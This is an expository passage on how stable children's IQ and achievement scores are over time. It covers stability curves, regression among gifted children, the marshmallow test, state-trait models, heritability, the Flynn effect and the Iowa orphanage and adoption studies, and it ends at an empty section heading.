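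Young children's scores seem to correlate less over time because the children change rank more than adults do, not merely because the tests are unreliable. Breit and colleagues corrected for measurement error in the 250 correlations for which they had reliability figures. This raised the whole curve, and the level it approaches in adulthood went from .80 to .90, but its shape barely changed. Psychologists usually test young children one at a time with long batteries, which keeps the scores fairly reliable, while adults often take short tests in groups.

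Bayley found that the stability of test scores rose from almost nothing in infancy to above .90 at thirteen. Decades later, Tucker-Drob and Briley (2014) found the same kind of rise in a meta-analysis of twin and adoption studies. The correlation between scores six years apart rose from just above .2 in infancy to above .7 by age twelve.

People's rankings on intelligence tests can partly persist for decades. Breit and colleagues cite a Scottish study in which scores at age eleven correlated .67 with scores 59 years later and .54 with scores 79 years later. But almost all of this evidence comes from rich Western countries. Only 52 of the 1,288 correlations came from Asia, Africa or South America, too few to show whether children's rankings are as stable there.

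### How long a score stays usable

A school that has a child's old test score needs to know whether the score is still usable. There is no agreed minimum correlation between earlier and later scores, but Breit and colleagues adopt a suggestion that .80 is enough for decisions about one person and .70 for decisions about groups. They use the curve to calculate how long the correlation stays above each level. The table gives their results for general intelligence, with two columns filled in partly from the formula.

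| Age at first test | Expected correlation after 5 years | Stays above .80 for | Stays above .70 for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | .62 | never reaches it | less than a year |
| 8 | .74 | almost 2 years | 9 to 10 years |
| 12 | .79 | about 4 years | more than 18 years |
| 18 | .81 | about 6 years | the rest of life |

A score from age four is therefore a poor basis for any long-term decision. A school that assigns children to streams at seven, as many English primary schools once did, would need to test them again within a year or two to meet the .80 standard. Scores from age eighteen meet the same standard for about six years.

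The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, as Breit and colleagues acknowledge. The .80 threshold still leaves a standard error of 9 IQ points, so about a third of children will score more than 9 points above or below their forecast. One child's score can also change a lot even when the correlation across the group is high. Breit and colleagues recommend retesting sooner after serious illness, severe stress or a dramatic change in schooling.

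The correlation also depends on the tests used. For general intelligence, it was about .10 lower when researchers used different tests on the two occasions than when they repeated the same one. Full batteries such as the Wechsler scales, which cover several abilities, gave more stable scores than tests built from a single type of puzzle, largely because longer tests are more reliable. However, people may do better on a repeated test simply because they have seen it before.

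### Children who start with high scores

Schools that select gifted children early assume that the children will stay ahead. Blanch, Escorial and Colom (2025), in *Developmental changes in high cognitive ability children*, tested this with data from the Twins Early Development Study, a large cohort. They selected 1,580 children who scored above 115 at seven. The group's average fell from 118 at seven to 115 at twelve, 112 at sixteen and 108 at twenty-one. Their scores also became more spread out, with the standard deviation rising from 4 at seven to 13 at twenty-one. Of the 207 children who scored above 130 at seven, most later scored lower.

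Regression to the mean predicts almost exactly these numbers. *Predicting educational achievement from DNA* reports that ability scores at seven, twelve and sixteen correlated .48 on average in the same twin cohort. With that correlation, a group that averages 118 should later average about 109, with an SD of about 13. Regression can therefore explain the fall without a special cause, such as boredom at school. Blanch and colleagues also found, as regression predicts, that the 388 people who scored above 120 at twenty-one had a wide range of childhood scores and had risen on average.

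A correlation of .48 is well below what Breit's curve predicts for these ages. The twins took only two to four short tests on each occasion, and the tests changed as the twins grew up, which probably explains part of the difference. A school that uses a full test battery should therefore see less change in children's rank order than Blanch and colleagues did.

Regression to the mean can be used to predict how far the group's scores will fall on average, but not which children will keep their high scores. Among the high scorers, scores tended to fall less for children who came from families with more education and better jobs, were more engaged with school, or had higher *polygenic scores*, which add up many genetic variants associated with a trait. Scores tended to fall more for children whose behaviour problems grew. Together, all the predictors accounted for about 27% of the differences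 in how fast scores changed.

Blanch and colleagues concluded that personal characteristics mattered more than circumstances. The figures support this only loosely, because family background was almost as strongly associated with change as one of the two polygenic scores. Cause and effect are also unclear for some predictors. The twins reported their school engagement at sixteen, when falling scores could already have made them less engaged.

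### Predicting school achievement

Schools usually want to forecast reading or mathematics achievement rather than a second ability score. Kim and Suen (2003), in *Predicting children's academic achievement from early assessment scores*, collected 716 correlations between early assessments and later achievement from 44 studies. They wanted to know whether the correlations differed only by chance or depended on the situation. If they differed only by chance, a school could rely on a single average.

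They concluded that predictive validity varied with the type of test, the ability it measured, the length of the forecast and the way the assessor gave the test. Cronbach's example from Vienna supported this. A school that wants to screen five-year-olds therefore needs results for its own test, given in the way it plans to give it and followed up over a similar number of years, rather than a general figure for the validity of "early assessment".

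How the test was given made the most striking difference. Ratings, in which an adult judges the child, forecast achievement best. A teacher who has watched a child for months may well know more than a stranger can learn in half an hour. But teachers who know the early rating may be influenced by it when they later judge the child's achievement. School grades are especially open to this bias because they reflect a teacher's opinion of effort and behaviour as well as what the child has learned.

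Breit and colleagues suggest that an intelligence score from age eleven is still highly relevant to achievement at sixteen, because the stability of general intelligence between those ages is above .80. Stability to age sixteen is above .70 for scores from ages eight to ten, but not for scores from age seven or earlier. These figures measure how well children keep their rank in intelligence, so the correlation between early scores and later achievement will usually be lower.

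### The marshmallow test

The best-known early predictor outside ability testing is a test of patience. An experimenter offers a young child a treat, such as a marshmallow, and promises a second one if the child can wait, typically for 15 or 20 minutes. The score is how long the child waits. In 1990 Yuichi Shoda, Walter Mischel and Philip Peake reported that children who had waited longer as preschoolers did better as adolescents in achievement and in social and emotional behaviour. The correlations were strong, but the sample was small, so chance could have changed them substantially.

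*The not so triumphant return of the marshmallow test* (Conversable Economist, 2018) describes the popular advice drawn from the marshmallow test results, that teaching young children to wait will help them do better later in life. A correlation between waiting and later outcomes can help forecast those outcomes, but it doesn't show that teaching children to wait would improve them. The children who waited had not been taught to do so in an experiment, and they may have differed from the others in many ways.

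Watts, Duncan and Quan (2018), in *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, repeated the analysis with data on 918 children, about ten times as many as in the original, concentrating on those whose mothers had not completed college. Each extra minute a child waited at age four predicted achievement about a tenth of an SD higher at age fifteen, or 1.5 points on an IQ-style scale. The correlation was half as large as in the original studies. When Watts and colleagues compared children with similar family backgrounds and early cognitive ability, the association shrank by two-thirds, to roughly half a point per minute.

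Whether Watts and colleagues were right to make that adjustment depends on how the variables they held constant are related to patience. Controlling for family income removes a plausible confounder, since a child from a poor home may have good reason to doubt that a promised treat will appear.

It is harder to decide whether to control for early cognitive ability. Patience may help a three-year-old sit through stories and learn more words, and the larger vocabulary may then help at school. If so, comparing only children with equal vocabularies would remove part of the effect of patience, and the remaining association would be too small. But cleverer children may also wait longer because they think of ways to distract themselves. In that case, the marshmallow test is partly an ability test, and controlling for ability is a reasonable way to find out whether waiting time improves the prediction.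 Both explanations could be true of the same children, and a correlation cannot show how much each contributes.

Other researchers defended the original finding. *Same Data Set, Different Conclusions* reports a preregistered reanalysis of the same data. Using the original studies' method of analysis, the researchers found significant associations with three of five adolescent outcomes. Neuroscience News' *Is the marshmallow test still valid* covers a reply by Armin Falk, Fabian Kosse and Pia Pinger, who compared the 1990 and 2018 studies. They maintained that children who wait do significantly better on a test of educational attainment ten years later.

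These replies conflict less with Watts and colleagues than their titles suggest, because Watts and colleagues also found that waiting predicted achievement before they added controls. Someone who knows nothing else about a child can use the waiting time to make a slightly better forecast, whatever the reason for the correlation. A school that already has the child's family background and ability scores gains much less from the waiting time.

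In the Association for Psychological Science's *A New Approach to the Marshmallow Test Yields Complicated Findings*, Watts also predicted that a programme that taught children to wait, without changing their broader cognitive and behavioural abilities, would probably have very small effects on later outcomes. The small adjusted association makes that plausible. But the prediction still depends on the choice of control variables, because none of these researchers taught some children to wait and compared them years later with children who weren't taught.

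## Why a high correlation does not show that a trait is fixed

The Scottish children who took a test at eleven were in much the same order at seventy, with a correlation of .67. A correlation that high can occur even when everyone's scores change a great deal, or when the order persists only because people's circumstances do. It therefore does not show that the children's ability was more or less settled at eleven, or that nobody could have done much about it afterwards.

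### Everyone can change while the order stays the same

Suppose five children score 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 on a test, and 97, 103, 114, 126 and 135 a year later. The average has risen from 100 to 115. The correlation is based on how far each score is from that year's average, so the 15-point rise doesn't affect it. These differences are −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20 for the early scores and −18, −12, −1, 11 and 20 for the later ones. Multiplying each child's two differences and adding the results gives 990. Dividing that by √(1,000 × 990), which adjusts for the spread of the two sets of scores, gives a correlation of .995.

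As Asendorpf (1992) explains in *Beyond stability*, a high correlation is evidence that people changed in similar ways, but it does not show how much they changed.

The gaps between children can also shrink. If the five children had later scored 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110, the correlation would be exactly 1, even though the weakest child would be 10 points below the average instead of 20. A school could achieve this by giving the most help to the children furthest behind.

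A stable IQ score makes it easy to overlook how much a child has learned, because test publishers set the average at 100 for every age. A girl with an IQ of 90 at four and again at twelve has learned a lot in between. Her IQ is the same because it compares her with other children her age, who also learned a lot.

Asendorpf stressed that stability is a property of a sample rather than of a person. He compared two imaginary samples of six people, with the same averages, spread and correlation over time (.49). In one sample, four people rose in parallel while the other two departed sharply from the pattern. In the other, all six departed from it moderately. A researcher who knows only the correlation can't tell these samples apart, but in the first it would be worth finding out what happened to the two exceptions.

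### Three processes behind one correlation

Even when children keep their order, a correlation does not show why. Suppose scores on a test correlate .70 with scores on the same test a year later. At least three processes could produce that correlation. In the equations below, scores are in standard deviations above or below the average, and their spread stays the same from year to year.

In the simplest process, each child has a permanent trait, T, and each test adds some random error:

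score in year t = T + error in year t

If T accounts for 70% of the variance in scores, the correlation between any two tests is .70, whether they are one year apart or ten.

Another possibility is a chain, in which each year's score builds on the last one and nothing else persists:

score in year t = b × score in year t − 1 + new influences

A child who learns to count early may learn to add early, and so on. The correlation after one year is b, and after k years it is b^k. If b is .70, the correlation is .49 after two years and .34 after three, and it approaches zero over time.

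The *state-trait model* combines the two. Each score depends partly on the previous score (the state) and partly on a lasting factor, L, which affects the child in the same way every year:

score in year t = b × score in year t − 1 + c × L + new influences

Once the spread of scores has settled, the correlation after k years is

m + (1 − m) × b^k

where m is the share of the variance in scores that L accounts for. (If L has an SD of 1, m equals c² ÷ (1 − b)².) With b = .40 and m = .50, the correlation is .70 after one year, .58 after two and .53 after three, and then it levels off at .50. The influence of the early score itself dies away, but L is still acting on both scores.

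Suppose a tutor raises one year's score by 10 points without changing T or L. The three processes have the same one-year correlation, but what happens to the boost differs greatly among them.

| Process | Correlation after 1, 2 and 3 years | Points left from a 10-point boost after 1, 2 and 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent trait plus error | .70, .70, .70 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Chain, b = .70 | .70, .49, .34 | 7, 4.9, 3.4 |
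| State-trait, b = .40, m = .50 | .70, .58, .53 | 4, 1.6, 0.6 |

With a permanent trait, the boost from tutoring is gone by the next test, because nothing carries over from one score to the next. In the chain, the surviving fraction of the boost equals the correlation, so a researcher who assumes a chain can use the correlation to estimate how much of the effect of tutoring lasts. In the state-trait model, the surviving fraction is b^k, which is .40 after one year, .16 after two and .06 after three. After three years, the early score still predicts the later one fairly well, with a correlation of .53, but only 6% of the boost is left.

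This does not mean that T cannot change. Under the model, a programme that raised the permanent trait would produce a lasting gain, but the equation does not show whether any programme can raise it.

### Telling the processes apart

Two tests are not enough to distinguish these processes, but several tests help. *State and Trait Effects on Individual Differences in Children's Mathematical Development* (Bailey, Watts and colleagues, 2014) compared mathematics scores on four occasions in two groups of American children, 292 followed from first to fourth grade and 1,124 followed from first grade to age fifteen. In the first group, the average correlation was .67 between neighbouring tests, .58 between tests two steps apart, and .51 between the first and last. In the second group, the figures were .74, .70 and .66, although about eight years separated the first test from the last.

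If each score depended only on the one before it, with a correlation of about .70 per step, the correlations across two and three steps would be about .49 and .34. The observed correlations fell much more slowly than that. But they did fall, which a permanent trait with a constant amount of error does not explain. Bailey and colleagues concluded that a lasting factor and earlier scores both affected later scores, and that the lasting factor had a much larger effect.

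Random measurement error makes a chain, in which each year's ability depends on the previous year's, look more like a permanent trait. The sociologist David Heise showed this in 1969, according to the psychology blog Replication Index. The error lowers every correlation by the same proportion, however long the gap between tests. If true ability has a correlation of .80 from each year to the next, and the test's reliability is also .80, the observed correlation is .64 after one year and .51 after two. A researcher who ignored the error would multiply .64 by itself and expect .41 after two years.

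The mathematics tests had average reliabilities of about .86 and .83. If we allow for this measurement error, a chain would predict correlations of .52 and .41 for the longer gaps in the first group, and .66 and .58 in the second. These are closer to the observed values but still too low. A lasting factor therefore still explains the results better, though by a smaller margin than the raw correlations suggest.

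For adults, a chain of very small yearly changes may be enough to explain the correlations. James Conley proposed in 1984 that the correlation after n years equals the test's reliability times s^n, where s is the true stability over one year. Asendorpf gives Conley's estimate of s for IQ as .995. With a reliability of .90, the formula predicts correlations of .67 after 59 years and .61 after 79. The Scottish correlations over those intervals were .67 and .54. The fit depends heavily on small differences in s. Replication Index gives Conley's estimate as .99, which would predict only .50 after 59 years.

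The state-trait model is also only one candidate. If counting well at six helped a child to add at seven and also directly helped her to learn fractions at ten, correlations would again fall more slowly than in a simple chain. Bailey, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *Risky Business*, acknowledge that many other models could explain the same data. They recommend judging a model partly by whether it predicts what happens when an experiment raises early scores. That is a much harder test than fitting correlations, because the estimate of b has to be accurate.

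### The lasting factor may be an unchanged environment

Psychologists call L a "trait", but it need not be something inside the child, because the equations require only that L stays the same. A child's genes stay the same, and her parents' income, the language her family speaks or the quality of the local schools may too. Bailey, Duncan and colleagues think L is probably a mixture of personal and environmental factors, and they warn that a stable factor may still be possible to change.

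In the 2014 mathematics data, a set of common measures accounted for about 60% of the variance in L. Because the set included household income and parents' education as well as working memory and reading, this result does little to settle how much of L was due to the children themselves and how much to their homes.

Arnold Sameroff and colleagues (1993) measured children's surroundings as well as their abilities, counting the risks in each child's family and social circumstances at two ages (described in Tucker-Drob and Briley, 2014, *Continuity of Genetic and Environmental Influences on Cognition Across the Life Span*). The correlation between the two risk scores was at least as high as the correlation between the children's own scores. Children with poor surroundings at birth generally still had them at thirteen. Researchers who tested only the children could easily have concluded that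 the children's incompetence was what persisted.

Sameroff's result removes the usual reason for ruling out surroundings as a cause of the low scores. It doesn't show that they were the cause, since parents pass on genes as well as living conditions. Asendorpf made a related complaint about psychologists who attribute stability to accumulated experience. They usually assume that environments are stable too, or that early environments have permanent effects, and he thought researchers had rarely checked either assumption.

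Whether L can change matters a great deal in practice. In the state-trait example with b = .40, suppose a family moves somewhere with much better schools. If the new surroundings add 6 points every year, and 40% of each year's advantage carries over to the next, the child's total gain is 6 points after one year, 8.4 after two and 9.4 after three, and it approaches 10. With the same b, a single boost of 10 points would shrink to 0.6 points after three years. The correlations among families who stay put would be the same whether or not moving raises scores.

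### High heritability and the seed example

One might reply that twin studies have already shown what L is. These studies estimate *heritability*, the share of the variance in a trait that is associated with genetic differences between people. They compare identical twins, who have virtually the same genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes on which people differ. If IQ scores correlate .80 in identical pairs and .50 in fraternal pairs, the simplest method doubles the difference and gives a heritability of 60%. It assigns 20% to the *shared environment*, meaning whatever makes children in one family alike apart from their genes, and 20% to the *non-shared environment*, which makes them different and includes measurement error.

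*Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* reports that heritability estimates for intelligence rise from about 40% in childhood to more than 60% in adulthood, and this pattern has replicated well. But heritability describes one population at one time, as Jensen accepted and Hamaker, Mulder and van IJzendoorn (2020) point out in *Description, prediction and causation*. If every child went to an equally good school, differences between schools would no longer add to the variance in intelligence, and heritability would probably rise, even though schooling would matter as much as before.

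The geneticist Richard Lewontin used seeds to illustrate the problem. Macmillan's *Group differences and environmental impact* gives a version with window boxes. A gardener takes two handfuls of seed from the same mixture and sows one in rich soil and the other in poor soil. The soil within each box is uniform, so height differences between plants in the same box are entirely genetic, and heritability is 100% in both boxes. But both handfuls came from the same mixture, so the difference in average height between the boxes comes entirely from the soil.

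The example also applies to forecasts. If the gardener measures the plants in the poor box at two weeks and again at eight, the early heights may well predict the later ones almost perfectly, because genes explain the differences between the plants and their order hardly changes. Every plant would still have grown taller with fertilizer.

Lewontin's example mattered because Jensen, and later Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray in *The Bell Curve* (1994), used the heritability of IQ to argue that genes probably explained part of the gap in average scores between black and white Americans. In *How heritability misleads about race*, the philosopher Block accepts for the sake of argument that IQ is 60% heritable among white people, but argues that we can infer nothing from this about what causes a gap between groups.

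The seed example shows only that high heritability and a large environmental effect are logically compatible, not that any particular difference between people is environmental. It is also simpler than human life, because no group of children grows up in a uniform environment and seeds, unlike people, have no choice about where they grow.

### Rising scores between generations

The difference in IQ scores between generations resembles the difference between the two boxes. In 1987 James Flynn, a political scientist, showed that in country after country each generation had outscored the previous one by 9 to 20 points, a pattern called the *Flynn effect*. Genes do not change nearly fast enough to explain such gains, so the cause is almost certainly environmental.

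Later research found smaller but still large average gains. *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, a meta-analysis, covers almost 4 million people in 31 countries between 1909 and 2013. Scores on full IQ tests rose by 0.28 points a year, or about 8 points in thirty years. Gains were largest on tests that involve solving unfamiliar problems, at 0.41 points a year, and smallest on tests of acquired knowledge, at 0.21. The gains had slowed in recent decades.

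Trends in test scores are now more mixed. *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, which extends the record to 2025 with more than 3,000 score changes, found trends ranging from a loss of 0.11 points a year to a gain of 0.30, depending on the ability. Recent gains also differ between countries. Polytechnique Insights' *Declining global IQ* reports average gains of 2.9 points a decade in Brazil, Russia, India and China, 2 points in the richest countries and 0.4 in the poorest. In Germany, Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024) found that students' scores on reasoning with figures fell by about 5 points between 2012 and 2022. Unless the kind of student taking the test had changed, such a fall is as hard to reconcile with the view that scores mostly follow genes as a rise would be.

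The meaning of these changes is less clear, because a test may not measure quite the same thing in two generations. If today's children have played with many more visual puzzles than their grandparents had, they may score higher on a puzzle test without reasoning better in general. *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect* reports that this problem limits how far anyone can interpret the trends. So the Flynn effect is strong evidence that the environment can shift test scores, but weaker evidence that it has shifted general intelligence. The effect is also a difference between people born at different times, so it does not show that one child can move up relative to her classmates. Whatever raised the average may have raised everyone together.

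### How environments can amplify small differences

The Flynn effect seemed to contradict the twin studies. If genes account for 75% of the variance in IQ, a figure that Jensen used, the environment accounts for 25%. The SD of environmental effects is then half the IQ SD of 15, or 7.5 points. A gain of 20 points would require the average person's environment to improve by more than two and a half SDs in a generation. Flynn calculated that the average environment today would have to match the best 0.1% of environments a generation ago, which is implausible.

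In *Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects* (2001), Dickens and Flynn proposed a way to reconcile high heritability estimates with large environmental effects. Dickens noticed that heritability calculations treat genes and environments as separate, even though people with an advantage in some ability tend to end up in environments that develop it further.

They use basketball as an illustration. A child who is slightly taller and quicker than average plays a little better, enjoys the game more and practises more. She improves, joins the school team, gets coaching and improves again. In an invented numerical example, each point of skill leads to practice that adds 0.75 points the following year. An inherited advantage of 3 points, present every year, grows to 5.3 points in the second year and 6.9 in the third, and it approaches 12. If the child instead has no inherited advantage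 but a keen neighbour coaches her for one year, her 3-point advantage shrinks to 2.3 points, then 1.7, and eventually disappears.

In this example, feedback works the same way for genetic and environmental advantages, but a person's genes stay the same. Dickens (2007) emphasizes in *What is g?* that most environmental advantages come and go, and they therefore rarely have time to build up. Identical twins raised apart both inherit the 3 points, and both are likely to get practice and coaching. A twin study attributes all 12 points to genes, although 9 of them came from practice. If both schools cancelled basketball, the twins would lose most of their advantage.

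The effects of a lasting environmental change can build up in the same way. Flynn and Dickens argue that this happens between generations, when longer schooling or more demanding jobs affect a whole society for decades. They add a *social multiplier*. When the average player improves, everyone has to play better to keep up, which raises the average again. With plausible initial changes, their model yields gains of 20 points in a generation.

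Critics of the Flynn effect say that the gains may not be in *g*, the general factor that psychologists infer from the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The gains are often not concentrated in the tests most closely related to *g*. Dickens replied by extending the model to many skills. If basketball games became twice as long, players' endurance would improve out of proportion to their shooting. The gains would not match the usual pattern of correlations between basketball skills, but people would still be better players, at least under the new rules.

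The model shows that high heritability and strong environmental effects can coexist in people, as they can in plants grown in window boxes, but not that feedback between ability and environment is strong enough to explain the actual gains. Flynn and Dickens offered their list of initial causes only tentatively. Part of the mechanism is less controversial. According to *A Response to Recent Critics of Dickens and Flynn* (2016), Jensen himself attributed the fading influence of the home to children's growing tendency to provoke and choose their own experiences.

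### Genes and the growth of stability

Tucker-Drob and Briley estimated how much genes and environments each contribute to the stability of scores. They pooled 15 longitudinal samples, mostly of twins, with more than 12,000 twin pairs. The key measure is the correlation between one twin's early score and the other twin's later score. If that correlation is higher in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs, genes contribute to stability.

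According to the summary by Blanch and colleagues, genes contributed almost nothing to stability in early childhood, while the shared environment contributed a correlation of about .24. As children grew up, the shared environment's contribution faded and the genetic contribution rose to about .65. Genetic factors accounted for almost all of the increase in stability during childhood.

Tucker-Drob and Briley found that the correlation between early and later genetic influences on test scores was low in young children and became high only by adolescence. The children's genes had not changed, so the effects of those genes on scores must have. This counts against the simplest version of the fixed-trait idea, in which genes set a child's level of ability from the start, because the genetic influences on scores at three should then be almost the same as those at ten.

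Two explanations fit this pattern, and twin correlations alone do not distinguish between them. Different genes may become active as the brain matures, and most of those that affect adult ability may be active by adolescence. Or children may gain more control over their surroundings as they get older, so that genetic differences in interest and talent lead to increasingly consistent differences in experience. In the second case, part of the genetic contribution works through books, friends and teachers, and could change if children's access to them changed.

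Tucker-Drob and Briley's results did not fully fit the Dickens–Flynn model either. The model implied that shared environmental influences would be very stable from the beginning, because social class and similar conditions persist. In fact, these influences were only moderately stable in early childhood and became more stable later. The model also implied that non-shared influences would be fleeting at every age, but they became moderately stable in adults.

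### The case that ordinary environments matter little

Stable correlations do provide some information about the environment. Between the ages of four and twelve, children change teachers and often schools, some of their parents divorce or lose their jobs, and some families move. If such events had large, lasting effects on ability and happened to children more or less at random, they would greatly change how the children rank. Yet Breit and colleagues' curve gives a correlation of about .6 over those years. Rankings are even more stable among adults. Tucker-Drob and Briley cite a study that followed people from age twenty to thirty-eight, in which early scores predicted later ones about as accurately as the tests' reliability allowed.

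Twin research also suggests that the share of variance due to the family environment becomes insignificant by adulthood, and Dickens, who is no hereditarian, accepts this. A review by Eric Turkheimer and Mary Waldron (2000) found that specific, measured differences in siblings' experiences explained very little of the variation in how the siblings turned out. Parents who worry about choosing between two decent schools can take some reassurance from this. In the kinds of families that researchers have studied, ordinary differences between homes probably have only small lasting effects on children's rank in ability.

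Shares of variance make effects look smaller than they are. If the family environment accounted for only 4% of the variance in IQ, the SD of its effects would be 15 × √.04, or 3 points. Assuming that the effects simply add up, moving from a home one SD below average to one that is one SD above would then raise IQ by 6 points, a gain that a school might consider well worth having.

A high correlation is weakest as evidence that a trait is fixed when the environment is stable, because a disadvantage that persists does not change the children's rank order. A correlation also cannot show the effects of conditions that all the children share, such as a national curriculum. Where able children end up in stimulating surroundings, the sample includes few less able children in the same surroundings, so it gives little evidence of how they would do there.

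The studies also don't cover the full range of environments. Tucker-Drob and Briley wanted to check whether genetic influences are less stable among poorer children, but their samples varied too little in social class. A new programme is outside the range because no child in the earlier studies took part in it. The nursery that might help the four-year-old girl catch up could be outside it too. If almost none of the low scorers in a study went to a nursery like that, the study's correlation would be nearly the same whether or not the nursery works. Adoption changes more of a child's surroundings, and for longer, than almost anything that happens to children who stay with their families, so adopted children's scores are more direct evidence of how far a change of environment can raise a low score.

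## What happens to scores when a child's environment changes

### The Iowa orphanage children

In the mid-1930s psychologists working for the state of Iowa tested two baby girls in a state orphanage. One had an IQ of 46 at thirteen months and the other 35 at sixteen months. Neither babbled, and neither could walk even with help. The psychologists gave both a poor prognosis, and the state moved them to an institution for people it classed as feeble-minded. They lived there on a ward with women aged eighteen to fifty, whose mental ages ranged from five to nine. Six months later a visiting psychologist noticed how much the girls had developed and tested them again. They scored 77 and 87, and at about three and a half they scored 95 and 93.

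The women on the ward had played with the girls for most of the day, and the attendants had bought them toys and taken them on car rides. In the orphanage's cottages, by contrast, one matron and a few reluctant teenagers looked after thirty or more children, who did many things in rows and in unison. Harold Skeels, the state's psychologist, and Harold Dye, who ran a similar institution, therefore arranged to move more orphans classed as mentally retarded onto wards of older girls and women. *A Study of the Effects of Differential Stimulation on Mentally Retarded Children* (Skeels and Dye, 1939) describes thirteen such children, all under three when they moved. Their average IQ rose from 64 to 92 in about nineteen months, and every child gained. The average IQ of twelve children who stayed in the orphanage fell from 87 to 61 over two and a half years.

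The group that scored lower before the move scored higher afterward, so the early scores would have predicted the wrong group to do better. Within the group that moved, early and late scores correlate .47. With only thirteen children, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −.1 to .8, so the study provides little evidence about whether the children kept their rank order.

The comparison between the groups has serious weaknesses. Skeels and Dye picked the twelve children only after analysing the results for the thirteen, and they chose only children who were still in the orphanage at about age four. The orphanage sent children to adoptive homes as early as it could, so a child who was developing well was more likely to have left by then. This would make the orphanage look worse than it was. Skeels and Dye replied that retardation had kept only one of the twelve from adoption, and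 that most of the others had stayed for reasons such as a poor family history.

Each child's stay on the ward also ended once the child tested as normal. Ending a stay on a high score means that the score will sometimes be high by chance. Chance does not seem to have mattered much here, because seven of the children took another test later and their average rose from 96 to 98.

Regression to the mean is a larger problem. If the orphans came from a population with an average of 100, a group averaging 64 would be expected to rise to about 82 without any help, because scores at these ages correlate only about .5 with scores two years later. Regression would then account for 18 of the 28 points the group gained. But it should also have raised the other group, from 87 to about 93, and that group's average fell by 26 points. Either the orphanage was holding children back, or the selection of the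 twelve was badly biased, or both.

The gains probably reflected more than practice at taking tests. The women on the wards did not know which tests the psychologists used, and teachers and medical staff noticed the improvement independently. *Adult Status of Children with Contrasting Early Experience*, the TCJ's summary of Skeels's later work, gives scores from two and a half years afterwards. The children who had moved scored between 63 and 118, and those who had stayed scored between 35 and 91. By then families had adopted many of the children who had moved, so the later scores reflect more than their time on the ward.

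### Adopted infants and their birth mothers

Skeels also followed a second, larger group of children, babies from poor backgrounds whom Iowa was placing with prosperous families. Time's *Nature v. Nurture* describes him as horrified to learn that some of the birth mothers were feeble-minded. He tested the adopted children to see how much harm the policy had done and found an average IQ of 115.

Skodak and Skeels (1949), in *A Final Follow-Up Study of One Hundred Adopted Children*, reported on 100 children who had joined their adoptive families before they were six months old. Almost half of the birth fathers with known occupations were day labourers, but none of the adoptive fathers were. Among the adoptive fathers, 14% had professional jobs, compared with about 4% of employed men in Iowa. The psychologists tested the children four times and obtained IQ scores for 63 of the birth mothers.

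| Average age at test | Children's average IQ | Correlation with birth mother's IQ | Correlation with child's own IQ at thirteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years 2 months | 117 | .00 | .35 |
| 4 years 3 months | 112 | .28 | .58 |
| 7 years | 115 | .35 | .71 |
| 13 years 6 months | 107 | .38 | – |

The 63 mothers averaged 86, and their children averaged 106 on the same test at thirteen. The children of higher-scoring mothers still tended to score higher than the other children. Both findings can hold because a correlation does not depend on the average score of either group.

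The adopted children also kept their rank order in test scores about as well as other children do. Breit and colleagues' curve, fitted to ordinary longitudinal studies, gives correlations of about .60 between ages four and thirteen and .71 between seven and thirteen, almost exactly what Skodak and Skeels found. These correlations alone do not show that the children were doing far better than their family histories suggested. All four tests took place after the adoption, so the correlations show stability within the new homes but not whether the children kept their order when they moved.

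The 20-point gap drew strong criticism, summarized in *Family environment and the malleability of cognitive ability* (Kendler, Turkheimer and colleagues, 2015). The psychologist Quinn McNemar argued that the tests had almost certainly underestimated the mothers' ability. Most of the mothers took the test after deciding to give up a baby, when people are unlikely to do their best, although Skodak and Skeels said that nobody tested a mother who was ill or obviously upset.

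Another critic, Munsinger, thought too many low-scoring children had dropped out. The published figures suggest this made only a small difference. The 39 children who left after the third test had averaged 110 on that test, compared with 115 for the 100 who stayed, so including them would have lowered the average by just over a point. Rising scores between generations matter more. Kendler and colleagues attribute about a third of the gap to this rise, which leaves roughly 13 points.

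Regression to the mean accounts for some of the rest, because children of low-scoring parents usually score closer to the average than their parents do. In *Let's Understand Skodak and Skeels, Finally*, Jensen (1973) used this to argue that a simple genetic model predicts results like these even if IQ is highly heritable.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose heritability is 70% and the birth fathers also averaged 86, since Skodak and Skeels believed the fathers resembled the mothers. In average homes, the children would be expected to score 100 − .70 × 14, or about 90. They scored 106. If 7 of the extra 16 points came from the general rise in scores, the adoptive homes have to explain the other 9. The SD of environmental effects is 15 × √.30, or about 8 points, so the homes would need to be about one SD better than average. Homes screened by an adoption agency could easily be that good.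 Jensen's argument is therefore consistent with high heritability, but it accepts that better homes raised the children's scores.

Adoption agencies practice *selective placement* when they give the children of brighter mothers to better homes. Horn (1983) points out that this makes the correlations between children and their birth mothers in adoption studies too high, because the child resembles the birth mother partly through the home the agency chose. In Iowa, a birth mother's IQ correlated .24 with the adoptive parents' education.

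Skodak and Skeels suspected that the true figure was higher. They compared eleven children whose mothers had scored below 70 with eight whose mothers had scored 105 or more. At thirteen, the second group scored more than 20 points higher. The two groups' adoptive parents had similar education and jobs, but those in the second group had about twice the income, more books and more money for private schools and camps. Skodak had tested most of the children herself, so their scores may have influenced her judgement of their homes. Placement would also have to be very strong to produce the whole correlation of .38. The mother's IQ would need to correlate above .6 with the quality of the home, and the quality of the home above .6 with the child's IQ. Some genetic influence is a much simpler explanation for at least part of the correlation.

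The children's scores had almost no correlation with the education of their adoptive parents. Homes could still make a difference, because correlations shrink when the homes in a sample are similar. Adoption agencies reject bad homes, and Locurto (1990) notes that adoptive families are usually well above average. Stoolmiller (1999) raised this restricted range as an objection to adoption studies in general. If home quality correlates .30 with IQ in the whole population but varies only half as much among adoptive families, the correlation among adopted children falls to about .16, and the share of variance that home quality explains falls from 9% to 2.4%.

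In Iowa, however, adoptive fathers' schooling varied too widely for a narrow range of education to be the main explanation. The SD was 3.5 years, and 23 of the 100 fathers had stopped after eighth grade. Years of schooling was probably just a poor measure of the homes. Many of the fathers were farmers, and Skodak and Skeels thought some farm homes offered children more than some homes of doctors and teachers did.

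### Children adopted after neglect

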